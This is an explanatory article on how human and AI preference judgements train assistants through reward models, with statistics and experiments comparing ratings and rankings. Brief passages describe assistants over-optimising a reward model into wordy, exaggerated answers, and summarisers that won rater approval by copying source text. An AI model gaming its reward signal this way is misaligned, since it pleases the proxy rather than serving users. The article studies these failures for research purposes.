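# Can rankings or AI feedback replace human judgement in training AI assistants? The evidence on rater bias

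## How comparisons by people or AI models train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Their developers first train them on an enormous amount of text, which gives them fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, Bergmann gives the example of a model that responds to "teach me how to make a resumé" with "using Microsoft Word", which is a plausible continuation of the sentence but doesn't help the user.

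Developers then turn the model into a useful assistant by training it further on judgements about which answers are better. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make those judgements, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another language model does. Human raters may be paid contractors or ordinary users. They make careless mistakes, disagree with one another, and can share the same biases. To address these problems, developers commonly ask raters to rank answers instead of scoring them, or have an AI model do the judging.

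### One prompt, from question to trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by the statisticians Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset that records what 1,500 people in 75 countries thought of answers from 21 language models. One participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

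In PRISM the answers came from different models, but a developer who is training one assistant usually samples both answers from that assistant. The answers can differ because the assistant picks words partly at random. Before this step, it has normally been trained to imitate example answers written by people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the whole procedure for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Most of the answers their raters compared came from a model at this stage of training.

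Next a rater reads the answers and picks the better one. This produces a preference label, which records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Raters can also rank several answers at once, so they don't have to reread the prompt for each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise labels, and ranking nine gives 36.

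A preference label doesn't include the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer gave the right name, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious than the other answer, so training on the label rewards all of these qualities together.

Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second model whose only output is a number. They often make one by replacing a language model's last layer with one that produces a score. The scores are meaningless at first. For the South African pair, training raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's, and a formula turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted chance that a rater will prefer the Ramaphosa answer. After many thousands of such adjustments, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made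 by the raters whose labels they were trained on, which is roughly how often those raters agreed with each other.

Finally, the assistant itself is trained. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the assistant slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times without a rater, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement and an assistant trained too hard on its scores learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers among the usual results. If the reward model has learned from pairs like the South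 African one that cautious answers score higher, whether or not the name is right, the assistant will learn to be cautious too.

The procedure produces answers that people like. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Some methods have fewer steps. Direct preference optimization, for example, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference labels, but it depends on those labels just as much.

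### An AI model in the rater's place

In RLAIF, a language model supplies the label instead of a human rater. This AI judge receives the question about South Africa, both answers and an instruction to choose the better one. Developers record its choice in the same form as a rater's and can use it to train a reward model and an assistant as before. Some developers ask the judge for a score instead, or use its output to train the assistant directly. In Constitutional AI, an influential early version of RLAIF, the judge's instructions draw on a written set of principles.

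Liu and colleagues describe substituting AI feedback for human judgement as replacing the probability that a person would prefer one answer with the probability that an AI judge would. The result depends on how closely the two probabilities match and on how training handles the difference.

### The two claims and the case for each

Rankings are meant to solve a problem with scores, which is that raters use the same scale differently. One rater might give two answers 8 and 6 out of 10, while a stricter rater gives them 5 and 3. Their scores differ, but both raters think the first answer is better. Bergmann writes that it is prohibitively difficult to get all raters to agree on what a given score is worth. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a widely read introduction from 2022, calls direct scores "uncalibrated and noisy" and proposes rankings as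 the solution. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise presents pairwise comparison as a way to handle inconsistent reward values.

The papers that founded the method favoured comparisons only for their consistency and convenience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same experience with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and added that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on artificial tasks. Some later descriptions go further. Haptic AI, a company that works on such data, credits ranking with reducing "the variance and subjectivity in the feedback data" on its page *Preference model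 training*. However, a method could reduce variance without reducing subjectivity.

In practice, the two formats are also more similar than their names suggest. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that the most common way to collect rankings is a scale on which raters mark which of two answers they prefer and how strongly. Developers often then discard the strength and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

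Proponents claim that AI labels can replace human ones, and much of the appeal is practical. Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000. The data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early ones. Developers must book raters with skills in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. An AI judge can label the same pairs at any time, for the cost of running a model. It also applies the same instructions to every pair, whereas human raters get tired and the workforce changes. Many teams new to the method skip human data altogether, according to Lambert, and nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mixture of human and AI labels went into their latest models.

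### Noise and bias

Whether either remedy works depends on the kind of error it has to remove. Noise is error that varies at random between judgements, as when a rater misreads a line, clicks the wrong button, or wavers between two answers that are about equally good. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming a 10% chance that any given response was random. Since random errors point in different directions, they tend to cancel when several people judge the same pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study of summaries of Reddit posts, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three raters did so 77% of the time.

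That gain is smaller than it might have been. If raters' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, the majority of three votes, each right 72% of the time, would be right about 81% of the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, some pairs were surely close calls, and some of the raters' errors may not have been independent.

Bias is error that tends in the same direction across judgements. Averaging doesn't remove it, and voting can make it worse. If eleven raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of picking the better of two answers, the majority will pick the better one about 92% of the time. But if the worse answer has some feature that misleads people, so that each rater has a 70% chance of picking that one instead, the majority will pick the worse answer about 92% of the time.

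Ziegler and colleagues seem to have encountered a bias of this kind. They used 60,000 human judgements to train models to summarize texts, and the results were what they called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred the copied summaries to reference summaries written by people. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalize copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suspected that some raters looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later described the summaries as high-quality according to the raters but fairly low-quality according to the researchers.

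All of those judgements were comparisons. The raters picked the best of four texts and never gave a score, so using comparisons did not remove the habit they shared. The next time, Stiennon and colleagues mainly changed how they managed the raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and kept only the raters who agreed with them often enough. Raters then matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time on one set of comparisons. This is probably an improvement, but it moved the raters toward the researchers' idea of a good summary, so its value depends on how good that idea is.

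### What "objective" can mean

People who call feedback objective may mean that it is reliable (different judges reach the same result) or that it is valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure). Or they may mean that the result does not depend on which group of people did the judging.

Raters can agree with each other and still choose a false answer. In another version of the South African question, one answer is a polished paragraph that names Jacob Zuma as president, sketches his career and offers further help. The other says only "Cyril Ramaphosa". Ten raters who do not follow South African politics all prefer the paragraph. Their reliability is perfect, but they have chosen the wrong answer, because Zuma left office in 2018. Ten raters from Johannesburg would presumably have chosen the other one. Whether the first ten rank the answers or score them makes no difference, because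 they believe the paragraph is better. An AI judge with the same weakness for polish would repeat the mistake in every similar pair, so its judgements would look consistent even though they were wrong.

Published agreement rates measure only reliability. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. An average like this combines pairs with very different levels of agreement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two pairs from Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data, one on which the raters split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous.

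Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the assistant to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers. To check how far the result carried over to others, they divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so the reward models had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But all five groups came from one pool of contractors who had passed the same screening test, so the check can't show much about people outside that pool. Most of the prompts were written by users who were not raters, so the raters had to guess from the text what each user wanted.

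How much this matters depends on the quality that the rater is judging. Some questions, such as the date of a battle or the result of a multiplication, have the same answer whoever looks them up, so someone else can show that a rater got them wrong. For some of these tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program that checks the mathematical result or runs the code, and use the outcome as the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that these automatic rewards capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out things like tone and style.

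*Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, says developers turn to preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which tone is kinder. Kindness of tone depends at least partly on how readers take it, and readers differ. If raters split 11 to 11 over tone, they may all have judged correctly, with half liking one thing and half another. In that case more votes will not settle the matter, and somebody has to decide whose taste the assistant should follow.

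Most answers mix the two sorts of quality. In the original South African pair, the name could be checked, but whether the advice to consult recent sources was responsible or tiresome was a matter of opinion. The preference label records only one choice between whole answers. The checkable part of the preferred answer may still be wrong because, as Lambert notes, that answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown.

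## What a ranking removes from a judgement and what it leaves in

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, by comparing specimens in pairs. A person who looks at the same specimen several times forms a slightly different impression each time. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* models these impressions as a bell curve around a typical value. When two specimens are close in quality, their curves overlap, and the worse one sometimes looks better. The share of comparisons that a specimen wins therefore indicates how far apart the two typical values are. In the simplest version of the law, which gives every specimen the same spread of impressions, a specimen that wins 76% of the time is one standard deviation above the other.

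Thurstone did not think this made the results objective. In *The Measurement of Value* he called the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective", and the checks he offered were for internal consistency. He also tested the law on people's preferences among nationalities, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. Such a scale can be very precise, but it measures the attitudes of the people who answered, not the merit of the nations.

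The formula that developers now use came from elsewhere. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It gives the chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

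Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers usually train reward models with this formula by finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Thurstone's curve has a slightly different shape, but *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports that the two models give very similar results.

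### Leniency cancels and shared bias does not

A rater's score for an answer can be written as a sum of four parts:

score = quality + leniency + shared bias + noise

Leniency belongs to the rater and is the same for every answer that the rater scores. The shared bias belongs to the answer. It is the amount by which some feature, such as length, raises the score that raters in general give. Noise is different each time. If one rater scores both A and B, subtracting the two scores gives:

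score of A − score of B = difference in quality + difference in shared bias + difference in noise

A rater's leniency raises both scores, so it cancels out when the two are ranked. Thurstone noticed that moods work the same way, since an observer who feels generous sees a little more excellence in both specimens.

Suppose a strict rater gives two answers 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives the same answers 5 and 6. They agree on the order, but their scores can mislead when each rates a different answer. If the lenient rater scores the worse answer and the strict rater scores the better one, the worse answer gets 5 and the better one gets 3. Rankings also remove more complicated differences in how raters use a scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers, one whose 0.2 and 0.3 are equivalent to the other's 0.1 and 0.9. Both will produce the same order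 as long as each gives higher scores to better items.

The shared bias cancels only when both answers have the feature to the same degree. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer and its extra length adds 0.85 to its score (raters in experiments do tend to favour longer answers). Under the formula, the longer answer will win about 70% of comparisons, when the correct figure is 50%. The observed share will usually fall between 61% and 79% with 100 comparisons, and between 69% and 71% with 10,000, so extra labels only make the estimate of the wrong figure more precise. Even if the shorter answer were better by 0.5, it would still lose 59% of the time. Ranking five answers instead of two doesn't help, because each of the ten pairs is subject to the same bias.

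A statistician can't correct this bias from the labels alone, because the labels would look the same if raters were unbiased and the longer answer really were better by 0.85. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as a fact check. A statistician can estimate how much length affects raters' choices and subtract that effect, but somebody then has to decide how much of it was justified, since some questions need long answers.

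Researchers who study school and university exams have faced the same problem. Pollitt and Elliott (2003), in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, describe examiners who used to judge each script against an internal standard and now compare scripts directly with one another. According to Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, these comparisons still rely on each judge's "internalised sense" of what better work looks like. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) gives an extreme example in which assessors who only counted the words in each answer would produce a reliable but invalid measure.

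### What a ranking loses

A rater who would score two answers 1 and 2 gives the same preference label as one who would score them 9 and 10. Liu and colleagues explain that pairwise data identify only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the predicted choices. A developer can therefore learn from rankings which of two answers about a drug dose is better, but not whether either is safe to show a patient.

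A ranking also removes how much better one answer is than the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that this can make training choose the wrong assistant. The proof needs only two assistants that differ on two prompts. For example, the first assistant might give better medical advice on one prompt, and the second might have better spelling on the other. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other cares more about the spelling. Their labels are identical, so any training method that uses only the labels must choose the same assistant for both developers, and one of them gets the assistant they like less. Collecting more labels would not help, because those would be identical too.

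Bradley-Terry estimates the size of the difference between two answers from how often people choose each one. If 95% of raters choose A, the formula gives A a lead of about 3, and if 55% do, a lead of 0.2. These leads measure how easily raters can tell which answer is better, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone will choose correct medical information over dangerous misinformation, so the two leads come out about equal. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody observes the percentages directly.

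In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone constructed a case in which choice rates mislead in this way. It has three specimens, A, B and C, and people's impressions of some vary more than their impressions of others. People choose B over A 71% of the time and C over B 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is 50% larger than the gap between A and B.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to ask raters how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In one experiment, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for training on the choices alone. In a more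 realistic training run, both methods produced the preferred answer about 51% of the time. But when the researchers weighted each pair by the amount raters would pay, training on the amounts led by 57% to 53%. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style.

These results suggest that the size of a preference is worth recording, though the payments were hypothetical and the gains in the realistic run were small. A payment is a judgement about the difference between two answers, so a rater's leniency still cancels out. The shared bias presumably doesn't, because a rater who overvalues length will offer too much money for a longer answer.

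### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some sets of preferences don't fit any scores. Suppose three raters rank three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters divide two to one.

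Hamilton and colleagues show that under the formula, a circle such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be as likely as its reverse. The three raters break this rule. If a different rater, drawn at random, judges each pair, that circle will turn up eight times as often as its reverse.

One person can also have circular preferences if different qualities decide different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds examples of this from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer separately for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. In one pattern, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The paper searched for such cases and chose which quality would decide each pair, so its examples don't show how often real raters have circular preferences.

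Analysts typically treat circles as noise around a single true order. That is reasonable when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, but not for the three raters above, who made no mistakes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes this argument about language models, whose choices can look incoherent when they pool several consistent orders. Analysts can instead keep the information in the circles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits the data into a part that scores can fit and a circular part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses models that predict the choice between two answers by considering them together, without needing a separate score for each.

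### When raters want different things

Rankings aren't harmed when some raters are more lenient than others, but it is more serious when raters want different things from an answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer B to A by 3 units. On average, B is better by 0.6 units (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1). But the labels contain only the raters' choices, and 60% of those are for A, so Bradley-Terry scores A about 0.4 higher than B.

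*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, including who the rater is. The paper's example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the assistant to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to the students who need the money.

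With two answers, the one most raters prefer gets the higher score, but this can fail with three or more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often and the data are unlimited, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70%, and B gets the highest score. If C were not in the data, A would get the highest score, so the order of A and B depends on a third answer that every rater thinks is worse than B.

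Fitting one reward model to many people's choices combines their preferences, as voting does, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. The analogy isn't exact. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas an assistant can write an enormous variety of answers and changes while developers are still collecting data.

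Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry will normally rank answers by average benefit if the hidden differences act like independent random errors with the same distribution for every answer, as ordinary carelessness does. In general, though, they prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited labels. The average is also a debatable target, because it gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous, and it requires somebody to decide that one person's 3 units are three times another person's 1.

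The researchers also tested the effect on real labels, from a public Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer for some pairs and the more harmless answer for others. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The researchers then built reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This penalizes answers that would score differently under the two sets of labels. The best version reduced the rate from 25% to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

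Combining judges' choices can hide disagreement between them, as a small example in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper shows. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, with five comparisons of each pair. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 look like indifference. In Bradley's later account, the test on these totals gives 1.07, far below the 6 or so that would be evidence of a difference between diets, while the test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.30. Thurstone had also warned that his law might not suit a group "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of a specimen.

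Bradley could run the second test because he knew which judge had made which choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a result that the mixture of preferences behind a set of labels can't be identified from anonymous pairs. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers, which show several of one person's choices together. Full rankings therefore have an advantage over pairwise comparisons, but developers lose it if they split each ranking into pairs and treat every pair separately.

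### The statistical case for comparisons

Comparisons are often quicker and less noisy than ratings. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others judged which item in each pair had the higher number. To measure both methods the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how many were wrong.

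| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time when comparing | Median time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
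| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was better on every task. This would be hard to explain if people compared two things by scoring each and checking which score was higher, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't. The gains were smaller for the taglines and search results, the tasks most like judging an assistant's answers. Those two tasks also had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers and would not reveal a bias they all shared.

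A comparison also carries less information than a score out of 100, since it has only two possible outcomes. Shah and colleagues found that the error of the final estimates shrinks at the same rate with either method as judgements accumulate, so the better method depends on how noisy each judgement is. When they estimated the actual quantities from five workers' judgements, the squared error for city distances was 0.330 with scores and 0.168 with comparisons. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy, scores were very slightly more accurate. A later and fuller analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reached the same conclusion about noise. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

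The advantage can be much larger when ratings are coarse. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) analyse users who give a thumbs-up to anything above a private personal threshold. Putting n items in nearly perfect order from such ratings requires the number of users to grow in proportion to n², whereas about n log n comparisons are enough. For 1,000 items, leaving aside constant factors, that is a million users against roughly 10,000 comparisons. The users in this model agree on the true order, make no mistakes and differ only in leniency, so the result shows the value of removing leniency and has no bearing on bias.

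Wang and Shah found that ratings can be useful even when nobody knows how each rater distorts the scale. In the earlier example, the strict rater gives 2 and 3 and the lenient one gives 5 and 6. If each scores only one of the two answers, assigned at random, neither rater has compared them, so a method based on rankings can only guess. The higher score is right if the lenient rater gets the better answer (6 against 2) and wrong if the strict rater gets it (3 against 5). Because the gap is larger when the higher score is right, a rule that usually picks the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is large, does better than guessing. One version of the rule is right 53% of the time here. Wang and Shah prove that such a rule always has some advantage, provided that each rater gives higher scores to better items. They have careful work such as peer review in mind, and accept that hurried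 workers may give scores that don't match their own rankings.

### Using ratings and rankings together

There is a good case for collecting both ratings and rankings, because they preserve different information. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to pick the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, with a limited number of judgements. Early comparisons can be wasteful, because a rater may spend time deciding which of the two worst candidates is better. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly show which candidates are plausible, and comparisons can then put those in order. In simulations, the paper's method for combining ratings and comparisons beat the few existing alternatives.

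Developers of assistants could do something similar. Many already ask raters how much better one answer is, so they could keep that information and also ask whether either answer is unacceptable. The extra question would bring back differences in leniency, since raters will draw the line in different places, but it would let them report that both answers are bad, which they can't do in a comparison. Lambert says in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone currently stores ratings separately instead of training on them.

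Adding ratings to comparisons would not remove a bias that raters share. Goldberger and Rudi's model gives each candidate a single underlying value, which produces both the ratings and the comparisons. If every rater overvalues length, that bias is part of the underlying value, so the ratings and comparisons will agree even though both are biased towards length.

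## Experiments in which the same answers are rated and ranked

Mathematics shows which errors a ranking can remove, but not how large those errors are when people judge an assistant's answers. To find out, several teams have collected both ratings and rankings of the same material.

### How often the two formats disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected five answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant, to each of 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and picked the better answer from each pair. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the same for 500 of the pairs, with four people judging each item. The judging guidelines for both tasks named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as considerations and left room for personal judgement.

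The researchers converted the scores into rankings, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and equal scores counted as a tie. They then checked whether the result matched the direct comparison. It failed to match in 59.4% of the human pairs and in 58% of about 42,000 GPT-3.5 pairs. (The paper's introduction attaches these two figures to the wrong judges, but its results table has them this way round.)

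These figures make it sound as if ratings and rankings usually contradict each other. However, most of the mismatches involve a tie:

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats recorded a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One format recorded a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

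People's ratings and rankings favoured opposite answers in only about one pair in seven. Mismatches in which only one method gave a tie are easy to produce on a seven-point scale. Answers of slightly different quality often got the same score, especially as about 80% of the scores were above 4. GPT-3.5's ties in the comparisons arose differently. The researchers told it to name one answer, showed it each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Many of those ties may therefore have come from the order of the answers, not from a judgement that they were equally good.

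With ties left out, the two formats contradict each other less often than the headline suggests, but they still agree poorly. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% for random choices. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Calculated from the table, kappa between the formats is about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

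The format may not be the main reason people's ratings and rankings disagree. Thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons, so differences between people could account for much of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choice in a comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same half-point rule to the table gives 63% agreement between people's ratings and rankings. By this rough measure, changing the format as well as the people did little more to reduce agreement, although the figures in the table pool three people's judgements, so they should be steadier than one person's.

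That explanation doesn't work for GPT-3.5, because the same model produced both sets of judgements. GPT-4 did only a little better, with a mismatch of 50%. In another test, the researchers collected scores for two answers shown together. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these disagreed with the scores for the same answers shown separately. Judgements therefore seem to depend on whether the judge sees the other answer, and not only on whether the judge responds with a number or a choice.

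People's explanations of a few judgements suggest how this can happen. For one pair, people comparing the answers liked one for its density and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the dense answer down for that density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite case, in which raters favoured density, so the examples don't show that either format consistently favours a particular quality.

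### What the choice of format did to the results of training

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared answers, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time. Choosing answers with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and choosing them with the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated answers instead, the model trained on ratings produced the larger gain, 5 points compared with 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that, in each format of evaluation, the reward model trained on that format does better.

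The evidence for this is stronger for comparisons than for ratings. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points, but when they rated answers, the one trained on ratings led by only 0.7. With 553 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about 4 points. A more cautious reading is that training on comparisons did better when people compared and about equally well when people rated. That is still a problem for anyone choosing between the formats, because a developer who evaluates assistants only with comparisons could conclude that comparisons are much better training data, while one who uses ratings would see no difference.

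### Students who used both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had each rater use both formats, so that differences between raters would not be mistaken for differences between formats. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each item. The students rated single answers from 1 to 5. At another time they saw the same answers in pairs, in a new order, and chose the better one or neither.

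Agreement between the two students was almost the same in both formats, with a kappa of .38 for preferences inferred from ratings and .40 for direct comparisons. The students reached the same result more often with direct comparisons (59% against 54%), but they also contradicted each other outright more often, with one favouring A and the other B (19% against 14%). Both figures were lower for ratings because ratings more often produced a tie for one student and a winner for the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev found "no evidence" that comparisons were of higher quality.

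The researchers inferred each preference from two scores by the same student, so a student's leniency cancelled out just as it does in a ranking. This result therefore doesn't show that leniency is harmless. They tested whether comparing answers directly has some further advantage, such as making small differences easier to see, and here it apparently had little or none.

Individual students were also inconsistent between formats. A student's ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 60% of pairs and opposite winners for 12%. For the rest, only one format gave a tie. Kappa between a student's ratings and comparisons was .50, so the results varied less between formats than between students.

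Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. But they didn't test how often the students would have changed their minds when repeating the same format, which they would need to know to establish this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, gives a rough idea. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). The sample is small and the task is different, but the result suggests that much of the students' inconsistency would have appeared even without a change of format.

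The study has other limits. Students on a computer science course may not judge like professional raters or ordinary users. The researchers left "quality" undefined to encourage a variety of interpretations, which probably lowered agreement in both formats. Each item also had only two labels, which weakens one of the more striking findings. The items with strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of about 25%, and the researchers infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. But two people can agree on a hard item by luck, so an item that is equally hard in both formats could easily cause disagreement in only one.

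### Experts who compared paintings

Comparisons did better in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colouring, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings from the same category on the same five qualities, making 45,900 judgements in all.

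To measure agreement, the researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the 50 paintings in a category and calculated Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for identical ones. It averaged .795 with comparisons and .697 with ratings. There were 15 groups of rankings, one for each of five qualities in each of three categories. The main text reports that comparisons led in 14 of them, with a negligible reversal for brush technique in figure painting. An appendix gives all 15, using a different calculation. Kappa for individual pairs averaged .373 with comparisons and .306 with ratings, and comparisons led in 12 of the 15 groups.

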